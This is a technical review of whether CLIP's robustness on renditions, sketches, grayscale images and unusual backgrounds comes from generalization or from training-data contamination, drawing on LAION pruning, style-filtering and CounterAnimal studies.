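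How much of the gain survives fine-tuning on ImageNet may depend on the pretraining data. Shi and colleagues fine-tuned their own LAION models on ImageNet. Measured against the single ImageNet line, the models' average advantage over ImageNet-only models fell from 19 points to 5 on renditions and from 16 to 11 on sketches. These comparisons are rough because the groups differ in size and accuracy. Models trained on YFCC were no longer above the line on ImageNet-R after the same fine-tuning. That could help explain why the YFCC models that Taori and colleagues tested showed no gain, since almost all the models in their study had trained on ImageNet at some point. The Instagram models, however, kept a large advantage on renditions.

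WiSE-FT avoids much of the loss by averaging the model's weights from before and after fine-tuning. With this method, Shi and colleagues' LAION models were 13.1 points above the single line on ImageNet-R and 16.8 points above it on ImageNet-Sketch, compared with 4.5 points below and 3.5 points above after ordinary fine-tuning. With two reference sets, the WiSE-FT models still had 7.4 and 10.2 points of effective robustness, so the gain doesn't come only from the choice of baseline. Shi and colleagues don't draw a firm conclusion, because it is unclear which test sets count as in-distribution for a model made by averaging two others.

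### How much room the test sets leave for newer models

CLIP scored 88.9% on ImageNet-R in 2021. Newer models can beat that by at most about 11 points, so ImageNet-R can't separate them from CLIP by as much as it separated CLIP from ImageNet-trained networks. The strongest vision encoders of 2025 and 2026 probably have similar scores near the top of the scale. With 30,000 pictures, the standard error of a score around 89% is only about 0.2 points, so the set can still detect small differences, but wrong labels and ambiguous pictures matter more as scores approach 100%.

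ImageNet-Sketch leaves more room for improvement, since CLIP got about 40% of its pictures wrong. Some of those errors are probably unavoidable because the set contains ambiguous drawings and wrong labels. The highest achievable score could therefore be well below 100%, and a model's score alone doesn't show whether its errors come from the model or the test set.

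## Does CLIP generalize to renditions, or did it learn them in training?

CLIP's ability to recognize renditions comes mostly from seeing them in training. CLIP models recognize many sketches that aren't close to any picture in their training data, but they lose more than half their accuracy on renditions when that data contains no clear renditions. The evidence comes mainly from two experiments on LAION, which at first seem to contradict each other.

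Training data can overlap with a test set in two ways. *Sample contamination* means the training data contains duplicates or near-duplicates of test images, such as a copy of a drawing in ImageNet-Sketch. *Domain contamination* means the training data contains images in the same style as the test set, such as a pencil drawing of some other object, whether or not it also contains duplicates of test images.

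### Removing the closest matches

Some test images are bound to be in LAION, because both come from the web. In *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023), Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues looked for near-duplicates by comparing the vectors a CLIP model produces for each image. They found near-duplicates in LAION for 1,553 of the 50,889 pictures in ImageNet-Sketch (3.1%) and 297 of the 30,000 in ImageNet-R (1.0%). ImageNet's training set had near-duplicates of only 18 pictures in ImageNet-Sketch and 104 in ImageNet-R.

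A CLIP model trained on LAION recognized up to 69% of the duplicated sketches, but only 35% of those without a similar training image. Some of this difference may come from the objects, since common objects are probably easier to recognize and drawn more often. Duplicates can't explain much of CLIP's score. Even if the model needed a training copy to recognize any of the duplicated sketches, the copies would add only about two percentage points to its accuracy.

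A training image can help without being a duplicate, for example if it shows the same kind of teapot in the same style. Mayilvahanan and colleagues therefore removed every LAION image that was more similar to a test image than anything in ImageNet was:

1. They measured similarity as the cosine of the angle between two image vectors, which is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction.
2. For each test image, they found the most similar picture in ImageNet's training set. Its similarity became the limit for that test image.
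3. They deleted every LAION image that exceeded the limit for at least one test image.
4. They trained a new CLIP model on the rest.

In symbols, with s for similarity, they deleted a LAION image x if, for some test image t,

s(t, x) > max s(t, z)

where the maximum runs over all ImageNet training pictures z. If the closest ImageNet photograph to a sketch of a teapot has a similarity of 0.6, a LAION drawing at 0.7 goes and one at 0.5 can stay.

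They added ImageNet's training photographs to the roughly 200 million images left in LAION after its internal duplicates were removed. The table shows the accuracy of models trained on the full set and on three pruned versions.

| Pruned against | Images removed | ImageNet | ImageNet-Sketch | ImageNet-R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 68.7% | 50.2% | 72.9% |
| ImageNet-Sketch | 8.3 million | 68.3% | 44.8% | 69.4% |
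| ImageNet-R | 5.7 million | 68.7% | 46.9% | 69.5% |
| Six test sets together | 12.4 million | 68.1% | 44.1% | 67.9% |

Pruning against ImageNet-Sketch reduced the model's accuracy on sketches by about a tenth. For a model with 68% accuracy on ImageNet, the line for ImageNet-trained models predicts about 14% on ImageNet-Sketch. The unpruned model was about 36 points above the line, and the pruned one was still about 31 points above it. Mayilvahanan and colleagues concluded that highly similar images are one cause of CLIP's performance, but not the main one.

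This method equalizes only the closest match for each test image. After pruning against ImageNet-Sketch, LAION still had 8.9 million images that came within 10% of a limit, compared with 131,000 in ImageNet. A model can presumably learn a lot about sketches from millions of fairly similar pictures, even if none is an especially close match.

Mayilvahanan and colleagues also acknowledged that sketches of other objects remained in the training data. They didn't try to remove every sketch, because that would require a classifier that recognizes sketches almost perfectly, and it wasn't clear which images count as sketches.

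### Sorting LAION by style

Much the same team built classifiers for this purpose a year later, for the study that also produced the cleaned test sets. Mayilvahanan and colleagues sorted the 200 million LAION images in four steps:

1. One researcher labeled 19,000 LAION images as natural, rendition or ambiguous, correcting the suggestions of a rough first classifier. The main criterion was fine texture, as for the test sets, so a blurry old photograph could count as natural but a heavily filtered one might not.
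2. The team trained several kinds of classifier on 13,000 of these images and set aside the others for validation and testing. The best classifier for natural images was a large CLIP model fine-tuned to choose among the three labels. The best one for renditions used the same CLIP model but only separated renditions from everything else.
3. They raised each classifier's confidence threshold until 98% of the validation images it accepted were correct.
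4. They ran both classifiers on all of LAION and kept only the images that one of them accepted with this confidence.

This produced two new training sets, LAION-Natural with 57 million images and LAION-Rendition with 16 million. The other 64% of the images went into neither set. The strict threshold left out many clear cases, and on the validation images the classifiers identified only 41% of the natural images and 35% of the renditions.

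Two more researchers later relabeled the 3,000 test images. The majority label matched the original for 93% of them, and the classifiers did about as well when measured against the new labels.

Some renditions probably remain in LAION-Natural. If 2% of its images were wrongly included, that would be about a million images, although many of them may be ambiguous pictures rather than clear renditions. Any remaining renditions would help a model trained on LAION-Natural, making the effect of removing renditions look smaller than it is.

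The classifiers also give an estimate of how common renditions are in each training set. The strict threshold gives roughly a minimum, and the default setting gives a more balanced estimate.

| Training set | Renditions, strict | Renditions, default |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.4% | 1.2% |
| LAION, 200 million images | 7.9% | 13.9% |
| LAION pruned against six test sets | 6.4% | 11.8% |

The last row largely explains the apparent conflict between the two studies. The pruned LAION set still had at least 12 million renditions, about three quarters of the original number, so the earlier experiment dealt with sample contamination but left most of the domain contamination.

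### Training without renditions

Mayilvahanan and colleagues measured the effect of domain contamination by training CLIP models from scratch on four sets of 57 million images each. One was LAION-Natural, and another was a random sample of LAION. The other two were copies of LAION-Natural in which renditions replaced 13 or 16 million of the natural images. The table gives average accuracy over five test sets of natural images and seven of renditions: ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch, and DomainNet's paintings, clip art, infographics, sketches and quick doodles.

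| Training images | Natural, cleaned | Renditions, cleaned | Natural, original | Renditions, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% | 36.9% | 22.0% |
| 13 million renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% | 37.3% | 40.5% |
| 16 million renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% | 36.9% | 41.5% |
| Random LAION sample | 37.0% | 39.6% | 37.6% | 40.7% |

On the cleaned rendition sets, the model trained only on natural images has less than half the accuracy of the model trained on a random sample. Replacing 13 million of its training images with renditions raises its accuracy there by 23 points, above that of the random-sample model, and lowers its accuracy on natural images by less than one point.

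The original test sets understate the effect because they contain stray photographs. These help the model trained on natural images, which scores about four points higher on the original rendition sets than on the cleaned ones.

LAION-Natural lacks both renditions and ambiguous pictures, such as collages and photographs with large drawn elements, so the missing ambiguous pictures could also explain why the model trained on a random sample did better on renditions. The mixed sets added clear renditions but still left out ambiguous pictures. Models trained on them did at least as well on renditions as the model trained on the random sample, so clear renditions are enough to restore the lost accuracy.

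Effective robustness also differed between photographs and renditions. On ImageNetV2, ObjectNet and ImageNet-A, which contain photographs, the models trained on LAION-Natural were as far above the ImageNet line as models trained on ordinary LAION data. On ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch, which contain renditions, they were much closer to the line. Training on renditions therefore accounts for most of CLIP's advantage on renditions, but not for its advantage on unusual photographs.

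Fang and colleagues had traced CLIP's robustness to its training images but hadn't identified what about them helped. When CLIP was trained on LAION-Natural's 57 million varied natural images, it didn't reach its usual accuracy on renditions. This is evidence against the idea that CLIP handles drawings well mainly because very varied photographs teach it to rely less on texture.

### How many renditions a model needs

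Judging by their share of LAION, the random sample contained between 4.5 and 8 million renditions. The model trained on it did nearly as well on renditions as the model trained on the set with 13 million, and going from 13 to 16 million added only 1.3 points. Most of the benefit seems to come from the first few million renditions, although the random sample's ambiguous pictures may also have helped.

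Mayilvahanan and colleagues also varied the proportions of natural images and renditions while keeping the total constant. They plotted average accuracy on natural images against that on renditions and treated the point furthest from the origin as the best mixture. The paper gives the best ratio as one to three renditions per natural image in the plot's caption, but as one to three natural images per rendition in the main text. The plot's labels (1:1, 2:1 and 3:1) fit the caption's wording but don't specify which kind of image comes first. The only ratio in both ranges is 1:1, so that is the only one the paper clearly supports.

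Whichever direction is correct, the recommended share of renditions is higher than in LAION, which has about four natural images per rendition. The recommendation also assumes both kinds of test matter equally, so someone building a classifier for ordinary photographs would have less reason to collect so many renditions.

In another experiment, the team started with a fixed number of natural images and gradually added renditions. Models that started with more natural images needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy on the rendition sets, so models do learn something from natural images that carries over to renditions. But adding a small number of renditions raised accuracy on those sets more than adding a much larger number of natural images did. Renditions also slightly improved accuracy on natural images, though the gains shrank quickly as more were added.

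### Could something else explain the drop?

Filtering by style can also change which objects are in the training data. Dragons, for instance, appear almost only in renditions, and some real animals may be drawn more often than photographed. Mayilvahanan and colleagues didn't control for this, and they expect LAION-Natural and LAION-Rendition to contain different mixtures of objects.

However, missing objects are unlikely to explain most of the drop. ImageNet's validation photographs cover the same 1,000 classes as ImageNet-Sketch, and DomainNet's photographs cover the same 345 classes as its paintings and sketches. If LAION-Natural lacked many of these objects, the model trained on it should have done worse on the photographs too, but its average accuracy on natural images was about the same as that of the model trained on the random sample. Gains in some classes could still have offset losses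 in others, so a class-by-class comparison would be a better test.

Scale is a more serious limitation. All the CLIP models in this experiment used ViT-B/32, a fairly small vision transformer, and at most 57 million training images. OpenAI trained its original CLIP on 400 million, and later models have used billions. However, the results show little sign of depending on the amount of data. As the training sets grew from 4 million to 57 million images, the accuracy of models trained on LAION-Natural on most of the cleaned rendition sets stayed at around 40% of that of models trained on equally large random samples.

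If the same ratio applied to the best original CLIP model, which scores 88.9% on ImageNet-R, a version trained without renditions would score about 36%, close to the 37.7% of the ImageNet-trained ResNet-101. This is only a rough extrapolation to a much larger model trained on seven times as much data, and it uses the original test set instead of the cleaned one. The ratio might also rise at larger scales, because a model that recognizes 36% of renditions has more room to improve than one that recognizes 90%.

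Mayilvahanan and colleagues argue that their conclusion should also hold for other architectures and training methods, because earlier work found that these have little effect on robustness. The earlier work did not compare large models trained on hundreds of millions of images without renditions, so it supports their argument only indirectly.

The model trained on natural images can also recognize some renditions. Its accuracy of 17.8% is far above chance, which is at most 0.5% on these test sets. CLIP does generalize from photographs to renditions, though much less well than you would expect from its usual scores, so the paper's description of good performance after web-scale training as an "illusion" of generalization seems too strong.

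### Learning from other styles

LAION-Natural removes all kinds of renditions at once, so it doesn't show whether a model could learn about sketches from, say, paintings and clip art. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2025) tested this on a smaller scale in *When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?*. They trained models on captioned images that were almost all natural, including photographs of every DomainNet class, and added images in selected DomainNet styles. They then tested the models on sketches from one group of classes.

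The experiment separates two abilities. *Domain generalization* is recognizing objects in a style absent from training. *Compositional generalization* is recognizing a new combination of a familiar class and a familiar style, such as a sketch of a dog after training on photographs of dogs and sketches of cats.

| Added to the natural images | Accuracy on the tested sketches |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 19.5% |
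| Other styles, no sketches | 30.1% |
| Sketches of other DomainNet classes | 19.2% |
| Other styles and sketches of other DomainNet classes | 28.1% |
| Sketches of objects outside DomainNet | 27.1% |
| Other styles and sketches of objects outside DomainNet | 36.9% |
| Other styles and sketches of all DomainNet classes | 44.3% |

Adding clip art, paintings, infographics and quick doodles to the training data raised CLIP's accuracy on sketches from 19.5% to 30.1%, even though none of the DomainNet training images were sketches. This 10.6-point gain is a little over 40% of the gain from also including sketches of the tested classes. CLIP can therefore generalize to a new style, and does so better when it has learned from several others.

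Oddly, adding sketches of some DomainNet classes to the training data slightly lowered accuracy on sketches of the other classes. Kempf and colleagues suspected that the model had learned a shortcut. If all the sketches in training show classes from one group, the model can learn that a sketch always belongs to that group. This shortcut fails in the test, where those classes are among the possible answers but are never correct.

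To check this, they replaced the DomainNet sketches with pictures from ImageNet-Sketch, using only objects that weren't possible answers in the test. Accuracy rose by about eight points without the other styles and nine points with them. The best model trained without sketches of the tested classes reached 36.9%, 70% of the way from the first row to the last. This improvement fits the shortcut explanation well, though some of it could come from differences between the two collections of sketches.

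These experiments also help answer the objection about missing objects. Kempf and colleagues kept the classes the same and controlled which styles each one appeared in. The model trained only on natural images still did much worse than the one trained on sketches of the tested classes, so style matters even when a model has seen photographs of every object. The absolute accuracies are low because the main models learned from only about half a million images, but the results held with base datasets of up to about 10 million images and with two other types of image encoder.

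Generalization failed almost completely for DomainNet's quick doodles, which people drew with a few simple lines. A model trained on doodles of some classes and on all the other styles recognized 50.7% of new doodles from those classes, but just 1.7% of doodles from classes that appeared only in other styles during training. The model had clearly learned to process doodles, but it couldn't combine this with what it had learned about the remaining classes.

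Kempf and colleagues first suspected that the captions, half of which named the style, had encouraged the model to treat doodles as a separate category. When they removed every mention of style, the model's vectors for doodles moved closer to those for other pictures of the same objects, but accuracy on the unfamiliar classes fell to 0.7%.

They then looked inside the image encoder. For each class and style, they identified the artificial neurons that contributed most to the model's answer and the strongest connections leading to them. The networks for doodles overlapped less with those for other styles than the other styles' networks did with one another. The average similarity was 0.218 for doodles and 0.268 for the other styles, with higher values meaning more similar networks. The model seems to process doodles partly through separate pathways, which would explain why learning about a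 class from photographs and paintings doesn't help it recognize a doodle of the same class. However, this is a correlation across a few styles, and the experiment didn't test whether making the pathways more similar would improve accuracy.

Kempf and colleagues suggest that compositional generalization also explains why CLIP did so well after the 2023 pruning. The pruned model could have combined what it learned from photographs of an object with what it learned from sketches of other objects. This probably accounts for some of its success. But the pruning removed images by their similarity to the test images, not by class, and left about three quarters of the clear renditions in place. Many of these were probably sketches of the tested classes, so the model may rarely have needed to combine a style and a class in a new way.

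Domain contamination is also a concern when methods are trained on several styles and tested on another, as in PACS and DomainNet. Many of these methods now start from a model pretrained on web data. Teterwak, Saito and colleagues note in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?* (2025) that this has dramatically improved benchmark results, but that it is unclear whether the methods themselves are getting better. If a model's pretraining data included millions of drawings, sketches are not a new style for it, even when the PACS sketches are held out.

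## Does the same pattern hold when color or background is removed?

The pattern holds only partly. ImageNet-trained classifiers lose little accuracy when pictures turn gray, so diverse pretraining has little accuracy to recover. Misleading backgrounds reduce their accuracy more, but CLIP's advantage on these images is much smaller than on renditions, and on one set of photographs CLIP does slightly worse than the ImageNet-trained classifiers. Which group of models scores better depends partly on which model the researchers used to choose the test photographs.

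### Grayscale pictures and color negatives

The four networks that Geirhos and colleagues tested recognized grayscale objects about as well as color ones. This is weak evidence that color doesn't matter, because all four had already classified the same pictures correctly in color. Such pictures are easy, so a network can still have enough cues without color to choose among 16 very different categories. Color may matter more for telling similar species apart.

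Wang and colleagues, who built ImageNet-Sketch, also tested a ResNet-50 trained on CIFAR-10. It scored about 92% on the ordinary test pictures, 87.7% on grayscale versions and 62.8% on color negatives.

Grayscale conversion tests whether the network needs color. It replaces the three color values of each pixel with a single brightness value, which permanently discards the color information. A color negative tests how the network responds to wrong colors. It subtracts each value from the maximum, which turns a green frog magenta and a bright sky dark but loses no information, because a second subtraction restores the original. Yet the network scored about 29 points lower on the negatives and only about four points lower on the grayscale pictures.

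Negatives probably lower accuracy for reasons beyond their wrong colors. In the two-cue model, removing a cue subtracts its contribution from probit accuracy, and reversing the cue subtracts it twice. Removing color lowers accuracy from 92% to 87.7%, or 0.245 probit units, so reversing it should lower accuracy to 82%. This estimate is rough because the model covers only two classes, but the actual score is 19 points lower. A negative also swaps light and dark, which reverses the shading and makes the picture unlike any photograph.

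Burgert and colleagues included grayscale conversion in their suppression experiment. The table shows some of their results.

| | Accuracy in color | Share of accuracy kept in grayscale |
|---|---|---|
| People | 96.9% | 99.9% |
| MobileNetV3, a small CNN | 88.1% | 85.9% |
| ResNet-50, basic training | 95.4% | 92.4% |
| ResNet-50, modern training | 93.1% | 94.8% |
| Vision transformer | 92.9% | 97.7% |
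| CLIP vision transformer | 93.6% | 98.4% |
| EfficientNet, a CNN | 85.6% | 98.7% |

CLIP does well, but so do some networks without its pretraining. When color was removed from the 800 pictures, CLIP classified about 12 fewer correctly, the ordinary vision transformer of the same size about 17 fewer, and the basic ResNet-50 about 58 fewer. Again the pictures are easy ones, since Burgert and colleagues mostly chose those that a ResNet-50 had classified with the most confidence. The networks' scores on the color versions are also too close together to give a useful slope.

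The full ImageNet validation set avoids this selection. Burgert and colleagues gradually removed the color from it and from four other collections of everyday photographs, and ResNet-50s lost only a little accuracy. Color mattered far more for most of the medical images they tested, and it also mattered noticeably for aerial photographs. When they suppressed shape and texture in everyday photographs and left only color, the models lost almost all their accuracy.

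Missing color therefore probably explains little of classifiers' trouble with sketches. The basic ResNet-50 kept 92% of its accuracy on the easy grayscale pictures, whereas an ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 fell from 76% accuracy on photographs to 24% on ImageNet-Sketch. CLIP's large advantage on sketches must come mostly from handling the other ways sketches differ from photographs.

### Cutting objects out of their backgrounds

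Xiao and colleagues used 450 test pictures for each of nine broad classes, including dog, bird and vehicle. To make backgrounds without objects, they cut out the rectangle that ImageNet's annotators had drawn around each object and filled the hole with copies of a strip of the surrounding background. They avoided programs that paint in missing regions, because such a program might put an insect back on a flower. For the other versions, they traced each object's outline with an algorithm called GrabCut and pasted the object onto a new background. They also checked the test pictures by hand.

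The table gives the accuracy of two ResNet-50s, one trained on all of ImageNet and one trained on only the nine classes. Random guessing would score 11%.

| Test pictures | Trained on ImageNet | Trained on nine classes |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 96.2% | 96.3% |
| Object on a background from its own class | 82.3% | 89.9% |
| Object on a background from a random class | 76.3% | 75.6% |
| Background only | 17.8% | 43.6% |

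The second row is a control for the damage done by cutting and pasting. For the ImageNet network, that damage lowers accuracy by about 14 points, and losing the information in the background lowers it by only another six. Comparing the first and third rows would make the network look more than three times as dependent on context as it is. The network trained on nine classes loses 14 points to the random backgrounds, compared with six for the ImageNet network. Xiao and colleagues couldn't fully explain this difference. Training with finer classes narrowed the gap by only 2.3 points, and more training pictures had no noticeable effect.

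"Noise or Signal" estimates that a network trained on nine classes needs the background to classify about 35% of the pictures. These are the pictures it classified correctly in their original form but not when the object was pasted onto a random background. The estimate is probably too high, since some of those errors must come from the cutting and pasting. A harsher test looked for the worst background for each object, and for 87.5% of the objects, at least one background made the network name the background's class.

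More accurate ImageNet models did better on every version, including backgrounds alone, but the accuracy gap between matching and random backgrounds tended to shrink. Xiao and colleagues drew lines through these results without reporting slopes. A line fitted to the logit-transformed accuracies of their five ImageNet-trained networks has a slope of about 1.5 for random backgrounds when plotted against full ImageNet accuracy, but only 0.9 when plotted against accuracy on the nine classes. Five networks are too few for either slope to be reliable.

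In a newer experiment, Bersch and colleagues varied how badly the background fits by pasting objects onto 260 backgrounds, making almost a million pictures. They measured the mismatch by how differently ten ImageNet classifiers represent the object's class and the class that originally appeared in the scene. All 35 models tested, including the one CLIP model, were less accurate on the most distant pairs than on the closest. Accuracy fell by 9–19 points, with an average of 14.5, or 9.9 after accounting for the difficulty of each object and background and for the object's size and position.

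The result depends on how the mismatch is measured. When Bersch and colleagues used distances between class names in CLIP's text encoder, average accuracy first fell and then rose above its starting level as the mismatch grew, although CLIP's own accuracy still declined overall. A mismatch measured with one kind of model may not predict where another kind loses accuracy.

### Animals in unusual places

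Pasted pictures look artificial, so Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, built a test set from real photographs. The set, CounterAnimal, has four steps behind it:

1. They downloaded 300–800 recent photographs per animal from iNaturalist, a website where people share sightings of wildlife, using animal names from ImageNet.
2. They removed unclear or wrongly labeled photographs by hand and labeled the background of the rest as, for example, snow, grass, water or sky.
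3. They measured the accuracy of one CLIP model, a ViT-B/32 trained on 400 million LAION images, for each animal on each background.
4. For animals whose accuracy varied by more than five points, they put the background with the highest accuracy in an "easy" group and the one with the lowest in a "hard" group.

The test set has 7,174 easy and 5,926 hard photographs of 45 kinds of animal. The CLIP model recognized 97.6% of polar bears on snow but only 70.9% of those on grass.

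The researchers sorted the backgrounds into groups by CLIP's accuracy, although the groups are often described as common and uncommon backgrounds. They checked afterwards how common each background was in the 100 closest matches for each animal's name in LAION-5B, a larger collection. The easy background was more common for 36 of the 44 animals they list. For polar bears, they counted 17 photographs on snow and one on grass.

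Other CLIP models also did worse on the hard group. OpenAI's ViT-B/16 fell from 73.1% to 56.6%, while an ImageNet-trained ViT-B/16 fell only from 85.0% to 75.0%. Wang, Lin and colleagues concluded that ImageNet models are more robust to these backgrounds.

Much of that difference reflects accuracy on the easy photographs, where the ImageNet model scored 12 points higher. ImageNet models have an advantage there because they trained on labeled photographs of exactly these classes. It is fairer to compare models with similar accuracy on those photographs. The ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 scores 81.4% on the easy group and 66.1% on the other. A CLIP ViT-L/14 trained on two billion LAION images scores nearly the same, at 82.2% and 66.3%.

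### Which model chose the photographs

CounterAnimal's photographs were chosen to be hard for CLIP, so the comparison with ImageNet-trained models is biased against CLIP. When Wang, Lin and colleagues used ImageNet-trained models to choose the groups of photographs instead, those models had the larger drops in accuracy.

The table compares the two versions using the published accuracies of 15 ImageNet models and 27 CLIP models, leaving out the CLIP model used to choose the original groups. The slopes are least-squares fits on the logit scale against accuracy on easy photographs, so they aren't comparable with slopes fitted against ImageNet accuracy.

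| Photographs chosen with | Models tested | Average drop | Slope | Predicted hard accuracy at 80% easy accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | ImageNet | 14.0 points | 1.15 | 66% |
| CLIP | CLIP | 16.6 points | 1.09 | 63% |
| ImageNet models | ImageNet | 21.9 points | 1.08 | 57% |
| ImageNet models | CLIP | 15.5 points | 0.93 | 64% |

When CLIP and ImageNet models with the same accuracy on the easy photographs are compared, the CLIP models are about two points behind on photographs chosen to be hard for CLIP, and about seven points ahead on photographs chosen to be hard for the ImageNet models. This slightly favors CLIP overall, but the two selections may not be equally strong. A background that fools one ImageNet model probably fools the others because they all learned from the same photographs, while the CLIP models learned from several different collections.

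All four slopes are close to 1, and three are above it, so these photographs show no sign of the shallow line found for the five-set average.

Chance also affected the selection. With roughly 130 hard photographs per animal, the difference between two groups can have a standard error of about six points, more than the five-point threshold. The model used to choose the photographs has an unusually large drop of 30.2 points, compared with 24.2 for the same architecture trained on two billion images. Its drop shrinks to 23.5 points with an average over 80 prompts instead of a single prompt, so the groups are partly specific to the original prompt.

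### Is the background to blame?

The hard photographs may differ from the easy ones in more than their backgrounds. In *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?*, Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues (2025) cut out the animals with a segmentation program, put them on a gray background and enlarged them. If the original backgrounds had caused the whole difference, the two groups should then have been equally easy. For a CLIP ViT-L/14, the gap between the groups fell from 15.0 to 8.5 points, so more than half remained.

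The cutout used for each photograph was the one CLIP matched most strongly to the correct label, which gives the model unfair help. But a method that didn't use the label left a similar gap of 8.8 points. With AlphaCLIP, a version of CLIP that takes the outline as a hint but still receives the background, the gap fell only from 17.0 to 15.2 points.

*Concept Regions Matter* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion by a different method, masking groups of related pixels to see which ones change CLIP's answer. It attributes much of the drop on CounterAnimal to viewpoint, the size of the animal and confusion between similar species. These can easily vary with the background. For example, a bird photographed against the sky is often flying and seen from below. CounterAnimal therefore overstates how much CLIP depends on backgrounds, though the gray cutouts suggest that backgrounds account for part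 of the drop.

### Does diverse pretraining help with context?

OpenAI's CLIP uses context. On Waterbirds, a test set of land and water birds pasted onto land and water scenes, it recognized 88.3% of water birds on water but 70.1% on land, and 99.1% of land birds on land but 90.5% on water, according to *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* (2022).

It is less clear whether CLIP relies less on context than other models do. Rubinstein and colleagues report 81.1% accuracy for a CLIP ResNet-50 on Xiao and colleagues' randomly mixed backgrounds, about five points above the ImageNet-trained network in the earlier table. Part of this gap could come from greater tolerance of rough edges, so we would also need CLIP's accuracy on matching backgrounds to isolate the effect of context. *From What to How* (2025) found CLIP more robust than linear classifiers to misleading visual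 associations, but much worse when class names were ambiguous or pictures contained text.

*Spuriosity Rankings* (2022) tested 89 models on images ranked by how strongly they show cues that merely tend to accompany a class. Training a new linear classifier for ImageNet on top of CLIP's image encoder significantly lowered CLIP's effective robustness, as it did on renditions. Adversarially trained ResNets had the lowest effective robustness, although such networks are far above the line on ImageNet-R. Xiao and colleagues also found that adversarial training didn't reduce dependence on backgrounds, so making a network less sensitive to fine surface detail evidently doesn't make it ignore the scene.

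Theory doesn't guarantee that CLIP's training method will help either. Xue and colleagues had explained CLIP's robustness with a model that assumed equally strong signals from the object and the background. Wang, Lin and colleagues extended it. In their version, if the background's signal is at least 1.5 times as strong as the object's, with the same variation among objects and nearly all training backgrounds matching the class, CLIP is wrong at least about half the time when object and background conflict.

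They also fine-tuned CLIP on pictures in which each of nine classes had its own background color 80% of the time. Contrastive training gave no meaningful advantage over ordinary training with labels, even when the captions named the color. This fits the earlier theory, in which only detailed descriptions of the object help.

More web data doesn't necessarily help. Training a ViT-B/16 on two billion LAION images instead of 400 million reduced its drop on CounterAnimal only from 20.9 to 20.0 points. Stricter filtering seems to have produced a better classifier in general, with little extra robustness to backgrounds. A ViT-L/14 trained on DataComp, a filtered collection of about a billion images, scored 89.3% on the easy group and 79.9% on the hard one, compared with 82.2% and 66.3% for the LAION version, but both models are within a point of the line fitted to CLIP models.

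The difference from renditions probably comes from what web collections contain. They include the drawings and paintings that ImageNet lacks, but their photographs of polar bears, like ImageNet's, mostly show the animals on snow. Pretraining on such photographs repeats the association between animal and background found in ImageNet and adds few counterexamples.
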